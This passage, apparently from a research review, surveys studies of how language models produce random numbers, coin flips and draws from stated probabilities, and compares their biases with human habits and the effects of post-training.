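People counted up and down much more often than expected by chance, while ChatGPT did so slightly less often than that. But ChatGPT almost never gave the same digit twice in a row, whereas people did so only a little less often than chance. A fair source would produce 300 digits without an immediate repeat about once in 48 trillion attempts.

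This does not show up in the overall frequencies, since each digit made up between 9.9% and 10.3% of ChatGPT's output. Harrison concluded that ChatGPT "more effectively avoids repetitive and sequential patterns compared to humans". Avoiding repeats is a fault, though, because a random source does not avoid them.

Harrison tested only ChatGPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to four post-trained versions of each. The models had to write lists of ten random integers from 0 to 10.

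The most common number of repeats in a list was three for both base models, as it is for a real random number generator. It was zero for all eight post-trained models, though a fair generator would produce no repeats in only 0.15% of lists. The same post-trained models strongly favoured 7 when West and Potts asked for a single number.

Writing lists brought every model's overall frequencies closer to uniform. Three of the four post-trained models with 70 billion parameters had more uniform frequencies than their base model, although their lists were less like random ones. Avoiding repeats makes the overall frequencies more even because each list then covers more of the available numbers, so judging the models only by these frequencies would wrongly favor those three over their base model.

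### Coin flips written by models

Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) make the fullest comparison with people in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (earlier titled *How Random Is Random?*). They asked six models to flip 20 coins at temperatures from 0 to 1.5, then split the results into overlapping strings of eight flips to compare them with human data.

The models had the same habits as people, and the habits were usually stronger. More than 94% of the models' sequences began with heads, compared with about 80% of people's. Eight fair flips switch between heads and tails 3.5 times on average. People typically alternate 60% of the time, which gives 4.2 switches, while most of the models averaged around five, even at high temperatures. At temperature zero, GPT-4 often simply alternated between heads and tails. Most models also produced too few long runs and too many strings with nearly equal numbers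 of heads and tails.

The order of "heads" and "tails" in the prompt affected models differently from people. In earlier experiments, 87% of people began with heads when the instructions mentioned heads first, and 67% did so when tails came first. Qwen 2.5 did the opposite, starting with heads 47% of the time when the prompt mentioned heads first and 91% when it mentioned tails first.

Some models were about as hard to predict as people. Van Koevering and Kleinberg trained a statistical model to predict the eighth flip from the previous seven. Its mean squared error was 0.149 for Llama 3, the same as if every flip could be predicted with 82% confidence. The error was 0.248 for Llama 3's successor, Llama 3.1, which is higher than the 0.243 for people and almost the same as for a fair coin. GPT-3.5 was about as hard to predict as people at high temperatures, but at temperature 1.5, 81% of its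 responses contained too few readable flips to use.

Llama 3 also began 638 of 655 sequences with HTHH, including 82% of those at temperature 1.5. Llama 3.1 splits text into the same tokens but does not show this pattern, so Van Koevering and Kleinberg attribute it to training. The repeated opening resembles GPT-4o's nearly identical lists in Jang and colleagues' experiment.

To see how models react to a streak, researchers put different histories of coin flips into the prompt and read off the probability of heads on the next flip. The human figures below are from Kleinberg and colleagues.

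| Source | Heads after HHH | Heads after TTT |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% |
| People, Rapoport and Budescu's data | 30% | 70% |
| People, Kleinberg and colleagues' data | 48% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 38% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 | 39% | 43% |
| Llama 3 | 58% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 | 69% | 52% |

GPT-4 behaves like a person with an extreme form of the gambler's fallacy, and GPT-3.5 like a person with a moderate form. The two Llama models, however, were more likely than not to continue a run of three heads. A model that alternates too much in its own sequences therefore does not necessarily treat every streak as a person would. Many models rarely produce three heads in a row, so the long histories in this test are unusual for them.

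Van Koevering and Kleinberg tested whether models alternate between heads and tails because they memorized coin-flip sequences from their training text. They found very few such sequences in web pages, Wikipedia and a statistics forum. In large text collections, strings of H and T came mostly from computer code, and an H was followed by another H 62 to 81% of the time, whereas models tend to switch. When the researchers gave models the first few flips of an earlier sequence, the continuations matched the original flips only about half the time, as expected by chance. These results make it unlikely that models copy recorded coin flips, but models could still have learned a more general idea of what random sequences look like.

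The wording of the task made less difference than the format of the answer. All eight descriptions of the task, including dice rolls and random walks, led to too much alternation. The alternation rate was highest when the prompt asked for a random assignment of patients to treatment or control, reaching 80% for Llama 3.1. But when both Llama models had to write the flips as one unbroken string instead of separating them with spaces, their alternation rate fell from 65% to 38%, which meant they repeated too often.

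### When a model sees its past choices

When a model writes a list, its earlier text can influence the next draw in many ways, including through its format. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) isolated the effect of knowing the past choices. Six recent models each made ten consecutive choices between two letters, with instructions to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other otherwise. The prompt listed the model's previous choices in one condition and omitted them in the other. The models reasoned before each answer.

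Without the list, most of the models favoured one letter even when the stated probability was 50%. The letter whose probability the prompt stated made up 94% of GPT-6 Luna's choices and 37% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. With the list, five of the six models chose that letter 49% to 55% of the time. They did so by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, compared with 50% for a fair coin and about 60% for people.

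The letter counts were also too even. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences and 46 of Qwen3.8's 48 contained exactly five of each letter, compared with about 12 expected in 48 fair sequences. People also produce overly balanced sequences, but nothing in the human data above comes close to an even split every time.

The sixth model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, switched in only 41% of consecutive decisions, and in 26 of its 48 sequences it chose the same favoured letter eight or nine times out of ten. The list reduced that letter's overall share, but only from 88% to 65%.

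According to Biesaga and Nowak, the psychologist Yaakov Kareev argued that people would choose each item independently if they had no memory of their earlier choices. Models without a record of their earlier choices meet that condition, but their independent choices favor some items over others. When five of these models were shown their earlier choices, they chose each item nearly equally often, but their choices were no longer independent.

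Alternation cannot produce uneven odds, so the models needed another method when the stated probability was not 50%. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 chose each letter a nearly fixed number of times per sequence. When one letter was supposed to have a probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41. Independent draws would give that count in about 12 of the 48. The other four models rarely chose the less likely letter at any uneven odds. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it in 5 of 960 decisions, although the stated probabilities would give about 166.

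## Drawing from a stated probability

When someone asks for a random number without giving the odds, a model that keeps answering 7 may have misunderstood the request. That explanation is much weaker when the prompt states the odds, such as "choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%."

Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o seven targets of this kind, with 200 separate calls for each.

| Stated probabilities | What GPT-4o answered | Total variation distance |
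|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 every time | 0 |
| A 70%, B 30% | A every time | 0.30 |
| 5 with 70%, 4 with 30% | 5 every time | 0.30 |
| Three options: 50%, 30%, 20% | the first in 98% of calls | 0.48 |
| 1 and 5 with 50% each, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 every time | 0.50 |
| Five options: 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | the first every time | 0.60 |
| 1 to 5 with 20% each | one number in 94% of calls | 0.74 |

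GPT-4o clearly used the instructions, since it never gave a number they ruled out. The 70/30 result alone would not prove this, because the model also answered A every time when the prompt stated no probabilities. But when Jang and colleagues swapped the two probabilities, all 200 answers changed to B. The stated probabilities determined which option the model chose, but it did not choose the options in those proportions.

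Newer models differ in how strongly they favor one answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer in at least 95% of calls for every target. GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer in 77% of calls for the 70/30 target, which is close to the intended 70%, but in 94.5% of calls for the 50/30/20 target.

### Ten ways of asking

Jang and colleagues then tried ten prompts on GPT-4o with five targets: a fair coin, the 70/30 choice, an even choice from 1 to 5, and two uneven choices among five numbers. Eight of the prompts asked for one draw per call.

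| Prompt | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.52 |
| Report of the model's past answers and how they missed the target | 0.47 |
| Apology for unclear earlier instructions | 0.48 |
| The same kind of report, but about "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Warning about mode collapse | 0.52 |
| Twenty example draws in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Four reasoning steps to carry out silently | 0.43 |
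| Written procedure with a random number the model makes up | 0.48 |
| List of 20 draws in one reply | 0.03 |
| Statement of the probabilities, from which other software draws | 0.03 |

Only two of the 40 combinations of a one-draw prompt and a target had a distance below 0.20. The silent reasoning steps reduced the distance to 0.11 for the fair coin, and the warning about mode collapse reduced it to 0.125 for the 70/30 choice. But the same warning increased the distance for another target, which gave 1 and 5 a probability of 40% each, 2 and 4 10% each, and 3 none. Always answering 1 would give a distance of 0.60 from this target. With the warning, the distance was 0.78, which is possible only if the model often gave numbers that should be rare or absent. The warning moved GPT-4o away from its usual answer but did not make it draw in the right proportions.

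The written procedure is the most informative failure, because it would work with a real random number. The model imitates sampling software by laying the options along a line from 0 to 1, making up a random number u, and giving the option at that point. In the 70/30 task, A covers the line from 0 to 0.7. GPT-4o followed the procedure correctly every time, but its 200 values of u were not random enough. They averaged 0.46 and all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A.

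On two of the targets, GPT-4o didn't follow the procedure either. Its answer agreed with its own u in only 37.5% of calls for the even choice from 1 to 5, and in 20% for one of the uneven choices.

Gu and colleagues instead put a genuine random number in the prompt. In one example, Qwen3-32B received 0.639 and a list of seven colours. It multiplied the number by 7, rounded down to 4, and counted from zero to reach purple, the fifth colour. With a new random number in each call, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a test for uniform digits. Those with at least 8 billion could also produce a normal distribution (a bell curve). This makes it likely that the failed draws failed mainly because the models lacked an unpredictable number, not because they didn't know how to use one.

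### What the gap shows

Jang and colleagues call the contrast between the last two prompts and the other eight the "KNOWS/DOES split," meaning that the model knows the distribution but does not draw from it. "Knows" is a modest claim for these targets, because the prompt states the probabilities and a model can describe them by copying. The low distance for that prompt mostly confirms that GPT-4o read the target correctly. Other software then made the 200 draws, and 200 fair draws from five equal options would average about 0.06 from the target.

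Lists have a different advantage, which is that the model can aim for the correct proportions as it writes. A list of 20 has correct proportions, whereas a single answer of A is equally compatible with a probability of 70%, 50% or 100%. Even a second item helps. When Jang and colleagues went from one-item to two-item lists, the distance for the fair coin fell from 0.45 to zero. If each item were an independent draw from the same probabilities, a longer list would reduce the noise but not remove the bias. Jang and colleagues accept that describing probabilities is easier than drawing from them, and argue that this matters because many applications rely on drawing.

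The gap therefore rules out misreading as the main explanation, but it does not show that the network contains a working 70/30 distribution that fails to reach the output. When GPT-4o chose its answer, its logits gave A odds of millions to one. A stronger test of knowledge would use a distribution that the model has to work out for itself, as it must when it simulates survey respondents.

### A switch at one half

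A model can miss a 70/30 target in many ways, and testing a range of probabilities helps distinguish them. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, using 100 separate calls for each value of p. A calibrated model's share of 1s would equal p. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share stayed near zero until p reached 0.5, then jumped to nearly 100%. At p = 0.45, it answered "1" in 2% of calls. Setting the temperature to 2, the maximum allowed, made almost no difference. Seven other models showed the same jump.

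Such a small difference in probability even outweighed strong word preferences. When "sun" and "moon" each had a probability of 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" 98% of the time. But when Yang and Zhang lowered the first word's probability to 49% in each of 11 word pairs, Gemini never chose it.

However, models do not always give the most likely option. In a version with three options, the stated probabilities were 50% for "0", 40% for "1" and 10% for "2". Across five models, the share of calls that returned "0" ranged from 0% to 100%. Some models evidently had a bias toward "1" strong enough to outweigh a difference of ten percentage points.

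Yang and Zhang also asked for several draws in one reply. The first still switched at one half, but the second compensated for it. At p = 0.49, models typically answered "0" and then "1", and just above 0.5 they did the reverse. To measure how closely the share of 1s, r(p), resembles a sudden switch, Yang and Zhang used the area between its curve and the straight line:

S = 4 ∫₀¹ |r(p) − p| dp

A model that switches completely from one option to the other at a stated probability of one half scores 1, and a calibrated model scores 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for all draws combined fell from about 1 with one draw per reply to 0.50 with two, 0.25 with three and 0.14 with ten.

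A model with no randomness at all could produce nearly the same scores, so this isn't strong evidence of progress towards randomness. Suppose the model always writes the number of 1s that brings their share closest to the requested p. With two draws it can write zero, one or two 1s, and with ten it has eleven possibilities, so its shares get closer to p as the list grows. It would score exactly 1/D with D draws, or 0.50, 0.33 and 0.10 for two, three and ten draws.

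The counts in the lists of ten support this explanation. At p = 0.15, independent draws would produce exactly one "1" in about 35% of lists, and three or more in about 18%. Four of the five models wrote one "1" in most of their lists, while Qwen3 wrote none in 98.8% of them.

This failure also occurs when the model has to work out the probability itself. Yang and Zhang described a common problem in genetics, in which a short piece of sequenced RNA matches two genes, A and B, equally well. Of the pieces with only one match, 1,000 belong to A and 1,500 to B. The model has to assign the ambiguous piece so that the final totals reflect the true activity of the two genes, which means choosing A with probability 40%. All five models worked this out, then almost always chose B. Software that handled many pieces this way would understate the activity of A. Because the models derived the 40% themselves,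 this result is better evidence of a gap between knowing a probability and sampling from it than a test that states the probability in the prompt.

The problem has persisted in newer models. None of the six that Foster tested reliably followed the stated probabilities without an outside source of random numbers.

### From coins to bell curves

Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models on a much wider range of 15 distributions, including a weighted coin, a uniform number between 0 and 1, the bell curve, and heavy-tailed distributions such as the Cauchy, which occasionally produces enormous values. For each distribution, they collected 1,000 numbers in a single reply and another 1,000 from separate calls. They then used a statistical test to check whether the numbers could plausibly have come from the target distribution.

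When the models gave the numbers in one reply, the median model passed one of the 15 tests, and the best, GPT-4o, passed six. With separate calls, ten of the 11 models passed none, and Llama 4 Scout passed only for a coin with a 70% chance of one outcome.

Small errors and complete failures count the same in these pass rates. With 1,000 draws, the test for the weighted coin rejects any share more than about 3.7 percentage points from 70%, so a model fails whether it gives the likelier outcome 74% or 100% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also measured the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the numbers would have to move to match the target. For a coin with outcomes 0 and 1, this is the error in the share of 1s. In separate calls, seven models had errors of about 0.3, as they would if they always gave the likelier outcome. Kimi K2's error was 0.18 and DeepSeek-V3.2's was 0.12, so these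 two varied their answers.

A model that always answered 0.5 when asked for a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 would score 0.25. Eight of the 11 models scored between 0.15 and 0.20, which is only moderately better.

Llama 4 Scout's single pass is weak evidence that it can draw from a stated distribution, because a biased source can match one target by luck. Jang and colleagues tested a smaller Llama model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, in separate calls. It came within 0.02 of the 70/30 target but missed a fair coin by 0.41. Convincing evidence would require one model to match several different probabilities.

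Zhao and colleagues conclude that models do worse as distributions become more complex, but their best model, GPT-4o, does not quite fit this pattern. In a single reply, it passed the tests for all three of the simplest distributions, none of the four intermediate ones and three of the eight most complex.

Gu and colleagues tested fewer distributions but examined the answers more closely. They made 1,024 separate calls to each of four Qwen3 and Gemini models, asking for a uniform digit, a uniform number between 0 and 1, and a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. None of the four models matched any of the three distributions. In the closest case, a correct source would produce such a large deviation with a probability of about 10⁻⁴².

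When drawing from a normal distribution, the models tended to produce values about half a standard deviation to either side of the mean rather than at the mean itself, where the distribution is densest. Their written reasoning generally described the target distribution correctly. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that each digit should have a probability of 1/10, picked 7, and added that there was no bias. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that its random number generator had produced 3, then answered 8.

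### Evidence that some models do better

Not every study finds the same extreme concentration. Jia Gu's group, which is separate from the one that made the 1,024 calls, asked eight models for about 100 numbers in one reply and recorded the token probabilities at every step (Gu, Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2026, *D-Models and E-Models*). If each number were drawn independently from the target distribution, these probabilities would always match the target.

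They sorted the models into two types. D-models, for "deterministic", generally put more than 90% of the probability on one number at each step, though the number changed as the list went on. These include Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. E-models, for "exploratory", spread their probability more widely, especially when the target was nearly even. These include Mistral Small, Gemma 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

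A D-model can still produce roughly the right totals. One target distribution had a 20% probability for the digit 4 and 10% for each of the other digits from 1 to 9. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and repeated this sequence with minor changes. The sequence has exactly the right proportions but is highly predictable.

The distances reported in *D-Models and E-Models* look small partly because the measure averages the differences over the options. In total variation distance, GPT-4o's lists were on average 0.06 from the nearly even target and 0.18 from a target that gave one number a probability of 70%. Qwen2.5's lists were 0.32 from the 70% target, slightly farther than a list containing only the most likely number would be.

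The probabilities at individual steps show how random each draw was. For the nearly even target, they differed from the stated probabilities by an average of 0.22 for Mistral Small, 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for DeepSeek-V3. These differences are large, but they look more like a range than two separate types. Only Mistral Small came fairly close to drawing each number at random.

The same study found little preference for particular numbers. When the prompt asked for 100 random numbers without stating any probabilities, GPT-4o's frequencies differed from an even split by only 0.004 per option. By chance, 100 fair draws would differ by at least 0.025 per option. All eight models had smaller differences than this, so their lists were too even. As with West and Potts's lists, balanced totals can hide a strong preference for one number, so this result can be consistent with the finding that GPT-4o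 answers 7 in 97% of calls when asked for a number from 1 to 10.

This difference in setup explains much of the disagreement. Only the first number in a list is comparable to an answer from a separate call, and it makes up 1% of a list of 100. Yang and Zhang found that the first draw in a reply was as extreme as a single answer. Gu and colleagues compared many lists from the same prompt and found that the first numbers did not follow the target.

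The two types do not predict how models behave in separate calls either. Given a 70/30 target, GPT-4o, an E-model, answered A in all 200 of Jang and colleagues' calls, while Llama 3.1 8B, a D-model, came within 0.02 of the target. The evidence for two types therefore concerns how models write lists, and is little help in judging whether they can make a single random choice.

Researchers also disagree about how D-models keep their totals in balance. If the models were correcting earlier imbalances, a number should become more likely when it has come up too rarely. *D-Models and E-Models* tested this, found correlations below 0.1, and interprets them as a sign that these models follow an overall plan. Yang and Zhang, by contrast, interpret the reversed second draw as a correction. Both could be right. A repeating sequence keeps the totals balanced without reacting to past errors, and in a reply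 of only two draws, a plan to write one of each looks the same as a correction.

### People and stated odds

People often vary their choices even when it costs them money. *Explaining Human Choice Probabilities with Simple Vector Representations* (2025) describes an experiment by Koehler and James (2009). They told people that a computerized urn held 30 green and 10 red marbles, and paid them 50 cents for a correct guess of the colour drawn. The most common strategy was probability matching, or choosing each option as often as it occurs, which here meant guessing green about three quarters of the time.

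If p is the probability of green, always guessing green wins with probability p, while matching wins with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.75, always guessing green wins 75% of the time and matching wins 62.5%. Always giving the likelier answer, as the models tend to do, would therefore win more often in this game. In the experiments above, though, the task was to draw in the stated proportions, so doing this was an error.

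The marble game differs from asking a model to choose with a stated probability. Koehler and James rewarded people for guessing correctly and did not tell them to choose green with a probability of 75%. People also made a series of guesses and could remember the earlier ones, unlike a model in separate calls. The game shows that people readily vary their choices in line with known odds, but it does not show that they could draw from a stated probability accurately or unpredictably.

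Some language models vary their choices in gambling tasks more than others. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fitted the same statistical model to the choices of people and five language models. DeepSeek and one of the OpenAI models almost always chose the bet with the higher estimated value, while people and the other three models varied more. All five language models distorted probabilities more than people did, behaving as if likely events were more likely than stated and unlikely events less likely.

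## Do models copy human habits?

Language models learn from human text, and people and models both favour 7, so the obvious explanation is that models imitate people. There are two ways this could work. A model might repeat whichever numbers are common in its training text, or it might have learned which numbers people write after someone asks them for a random one. A perfect predictor of human text would do the latter:

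P(n | request) = share of such requests in human text that people answer with n

The two versions make different predictions. If models repeat common numbers, they should favour small and round ones in every language, because those numbers are common in every language. If models imitate people's answers when asked for a random number, their favourites should match people's and vary between languages as people's do. Either way, base models should already have these favourites.

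### Common numbers

Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, counted 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of speech and writing. The number 1 made up 18.1% of all whole numbers, and 2 made up 10.8%. Round numbers were far more common than their neighbours. The corpus contains 14,819 uses of 100, compared with 881 of 99 and 429 of 101.

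A model that just repeated common numbers would often answer 1, 2 or 10 when asked for a number from 1 to 100. Post-trained models almost never answer 1. Even base models answer 1 less often than the average number in that range, so their answers depend on the request and not just on how common each number is.

In other tasks, common numbers do seem to have an advantage. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 count the items in a list. Their accuracy depended more on how common the correct number is in web text than on how large it is.

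Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, looked for a similar effect in arithmetic. Benford's law describes the first digits of many real-world numbers, such as populations and prices:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of numbers start with 1 and less than 5% start with 9. Shao and colleagues found a similar skew towards small digits in the 22.4 terabytes of text used to train the open model OLMo 2. They then gave six open models seven kinds of arithmetic problem, chosen so that each digit made up 10% of the digits in the correct answers. The models wrote small digits too often. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, and the skew was stronger among the first wrong digits of incorrect answers.

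To find the source, Shao and colleagues scored each neuron by how strongly its output favours each digit over the others. The scores, summed over the whole model, had a correlation of 0.949 with the digits' frequencies in the training text. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because there are only ten digits and any two profiles that fall steadily from 1 to 9 would correlate strongly.

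The intervention by Shao and colleagues is better evidence. They switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured 1, only while the model was writing digits. The share of 1s fell in all 16 combinations of four models and four tasks, in one case from 21.6% to 10.7%. But accuracy hardly changed. On one task, Qwen2.5-7B newly solved 5.0% of all the problems, but its overall accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points, so it must have newly failed about 5.8%.

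The experiment shows that these neurons contribute to the excess of 1s, but it does not show that the training text caused them to do so. Shao and colleagues say that showing this would require changing the training data. The neuron edits that changed how often Qwen3 models answered 17 have the same limitation, and Huang and Liu also leave open how the preference arose in training. A bias towards 1 also cannot explain why models answer 7 or 42.

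In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of number frequency in a setting closer to random choice. Their prompts described, for example, a bag with 50 blue and 84 red marbles, and they measured the probability the model gave each colour for a marble drawn blindly. Base models tended to be further from the correct odds when one of the two numbers was much more common in text than the other (correlations of 0.55 to 0.71). The four GPT chat models showed the opposite relationship.

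This may have little to do with frequency. Small numbers are more common, so a large gap in frequency often means that one colour heavily outnumbers the other. Such bags are hardest for a model that always gives roughly even odds and easiest for one that always picks the more numerous colour. These two habits alone could produce the opposite correlations.

### Comparing base and post-trained models

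The most thorough test of whether models imitate people's random picks is Ansari's study of October 2026, which computes the probability of each whole number n directly:

P(n) = Σᵥ [ Πᵢ P(vᵢ | prompt, v₁ … vᵢ₋₁) ] × P(stop | prompt, v)

Here v is a way of writing n in tokens. Most models have different tokens for "17" with and without a space in front, so Ansari computed both probabilities and added them. For a range from 1 to 100, this takes at most 200 short runs of the network. The calculation can distinguish a number with a probability of 0.1% from one with 0.001%, which a hundred sampled answers could not do.

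Ansari then divided each P(n) by the total for the whole range, which is the probability that the model gives a valid answer. This total needs checking because the base version of Mistral-7B looked like the most uniform model in the study, even though only 2.7% of its probability was on valid answers. Ansari left out every case with a total below 10%.

Fifteen models had usable results both before and after post-training. Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so their prompt included two solved examples, which answered 4 for the range 1 to 7 and 9 for the range 1 to 12. For the post-trained models, Ansari began the reply with "Answer: " so that both versions had to give a number next.

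Some favourites were present before post-training. Of 16 base models, 11 were most likely to choose 7 from the numbers 1 to 10, and 13 were most likely to choose 3 from 1 to 5. West and Potts also found that 7 was the most common answer from the Llama 3.1 base models, though by a much smaller margin than after post-training.

In larger ranges, the base model's favourite number did not predict the post-trained model's. When choosing from 1 to 30, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17, with a probability of 18%, while the post-trained version gave 15 with a probability of 99%. Gemma 3 4B went from no preference for 17 to choosing it almost every time. The probability of 17 rose in ten of the 15 model pairs and fell in five.

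The match with people's favourites is also limited to small ranges. People are often said to favour 17 when choosing between 1 and 20, but the post-trained models most often favoured 14, followed by 13. The favourite was 17 in only two of the 33 combinations of model and prompt format. Ansari had no human data for the same ranges above 10, so it is unclear how closely the models match people there.

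The evidence on language is weaker still. Coronado-Blázquez found that models' favourites change with the language of the prompt, but the changes did not consistently match the preferences of that language's speakers. The models tested were also chat models. A better test would use base models in several languages, but Ansari's prompts were all in English.

### Testing the human exclusions

Models and people can use the same strategy even if they favour different numbers. Kubovy and Psotka conjectured that people arrive at 7 by ruling out endpoints, the midpoint, even numbers and multiples of 3. Ansari tested each of these exclusions separately. The table shows medians across models, where 1 means no preference and lower values mean avoidance.

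| Comparison | 1–30, base | 1–30, post-trained | 1–100, base | 1–100, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest number vs. average interior number | 0.32 | below 0.0001 | 0.36 | below 0.0001 |
| Highest number vs. average interior number | 0.30 | below 0.0001 | 0.41 | below 0.0001 |
| Odd vs. even | 1.01 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 2.09 |
| Prime vs. non-prime | 1.07 | 2.10 | 1.10 | 1.52 |
| Multiples of 10 vs. fair share | 1.12 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
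| Other multiples of 5 vs. fair share | 1.33 | 0.59 | 1.10 | 0.16 |

Models match people most clearly in avoiding endpoints. Base models give endpoints less than half as often as other numbers in these ranges, and post-trained models almost never do. The two solved examples may have contributed to the base models' result, since their answers, 4 and 9, were not endpoints of their ranges.

The preference for odd numbers was harder to measure, because a model that answers 17 with a probability of 98% will seem to favour odd numbers in general even if it only favours 17. Ansari therefore removed each model's favourite number, the endpoints and the multiples of 5 before comparing odd with even. When the range was 1 to 100, 27 of the 33 post-trained combinations still favoured odd numbers. When it was 1 to 30, only 21 did, which could easily be chance.

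Models do not avoid the midpoint the way the conjecture predicts. In the range 1 to 5, the midpoint, 3, is usually the favourite. In larger ranges the exact midpoint is usually a multiple of 5, so Ansari used the nearest number that is not, such as 16 for 1 to 30. These numbers ranked about average or higher, except in the range 1 to 100, where post-trained models chose 51 slightly less often than most numbers.

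The result for multiples of 3 is ambiguous. Once even numbers and multiples of 5 are excluded, the only non-primes left between 1 and 30 are 9, 21 and 27, all multiples of 3. A bias toward primes would therefore look the same as a bias against multiples of 3. Telling them apart would require a range up to about 1,000, which contains many non-primes, such as 77 and 91, that are not multiples of 2, 3 or 5.

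The favourites often break the rules. The most common favourite from 1 to 100 is 42, which is even and a multiple of 3, and another favourite, 14, is also even. Post-trained models tend to avoid endpoints and, in the largest range, even numbers, as people supposedly do, but they do not seem to follow the full strategy.

### The problem of round numbers

Apart from the endpoints, the largest change in the table is in the round numbers. Base models choose multiples of 10 about as often as expected by chance, while post-trained models almost never choose them when picking from 1 to 100. The figures for 1 to 30 are less reliable because they depend only on 10 and 20.

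Some other models show a milder form of this avoidance. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) measured how often models preferred one item to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini preferred multiples of 10 37% of the time, where 50% would mean indifference. Most of the other models did not avoid them. Stating a preference is also a different task from picking at random.

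Round numbers are a problem for the idea that models simply imitate web text. Repeating the numbers common in that text would produce too many round ones, while imitating people's random picks would produce too few, since multiples of 10 were the least popular answers in Veritasium's survey. But if models picked up this human habit from web text, base models should avoid round numbers too, since they learned from the same text, and they don't.

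One possible reason is that base models rarely see people answer such requests. Another is that a prompt with solved examples looks as much like a computer program's output as like a conversation, and a program would not avoid round numbers. In either case, post-training must bring out the avoidance of round numbers or add it.

Ansari suggests that post-training data contains human habits of number choice. People write some of the example conversations that companies use to train chat models, and a few could include numbers that the writers picked at random. Ansari did not test this, saying that the post-training data is not public for any of the models in the study.

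The study includes OLMo 2, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that its developers released the example conversations, preference data and training code. Researchers could search this data for requests for random numbers, count the answers, and then retrain the model without those examples. OLMo 2 would be a good test case because the 7-billion-parameter base model's choices were the most uniform of all those with usable results. For numbers from 1 to 30, its distance from uniform rose from 0.06 to 0.52 after post-training.

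Some evidence already counts against the simple hypothesis that post-training teaches every model the same human habit. If it did, the models' favourites should become more alike, but above 10 they differ widely. From 1 to 30, the four post-trained Qwen3 models favoured 25, 15, 17 and 17, even though they probably share much of their post-training data. A model might instead learn only that a random number should not look round, and settle on a particular number for other reasons.

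### Can a model learn a fair distribution?

Perhaps base models are only roughly uniform because predicting text is a poor way to learn probabilities. This is hard to check because nobody knows the true distribution of human text. Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues avoided this problem in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?* by inventing a language with known probabilities. Its sentences are the numbers from zero to two million written in English words, such as "forty six thousand seven hundred and seven".

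They trained small models of 6.3 million parameters from scratch, each on numbers drawn from a different distribution. Each training set contained a tenth as many numbers as the language. The table shows how far the models were from the true distribution early and late in training, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match.

| Distribution of the training numbers | Early | Late |
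|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.228 | 0.004 |
| Wave that repeats every 10 numbers | 0.427 | 0.007 |
| Steady increase | 0.387 | 0.029 |
| Binomial (a narrow peak at one million) | 82.1 | 24.9 |
| Wave that repeats every 3 numbers | 0.688 | 0.732 |

The binomial figure stays high even though the model's curve follows the peak well, because this measure is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. The model does fail on the wave that repeats every 3 numbers. In that wave, a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 is about 14 times as likely as the next number, but the model gave both roughly the same probability. The last word of a number gives its last digit, which is enough to follow a pattern that repeats every 10 numbers. Divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits, so the model would have to do arithmetic.

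So a network that only predicts text can learn to give nearly uniform answers if its training text contains them. The failure on multiples of 3 matters less for random picks from 1 to 100, since a large model could learn a separate probability for each number.

Even the model trained on uniform numbers was biased. It produced the numbers from one to ten and the multiples of ten too often, and "one" most of all. These are the numbers that most often appear inside longer ones, such as "two hundred and one". Ranga and colleagues conclude that the model does not fully account for the context in which these words appeared in training. Numbers in the training data often ended after the word "one", and the model seems to have carried this pattern over to cases where "one" is the first word. The bias remained when they trained a model on every number in the language.

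If larger models have the same bias, it would make them favour small and round numbers. Post-trained models favour larger, less round numbers, so the bias cannot explain their favourites.

### One person or a population

Imitating people can mean two different things. A model that imitates a population should vary its answers as a crowd does, while a model that imitates one person with a fixed number should give that number in every call. If w stands for the writer, the population's answers are a mixture:

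P(n | request) = Σ_w P(w | request) × P(n | w, request)

A base model usually has little information about who is writing, so its best prediction averages over many possible writers. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) calls this distribution estimation and contrasts it with response prediction, where the goal is a single good answer. In response prediction, as in the marble game, the best strategy is to always give the most likely answer.

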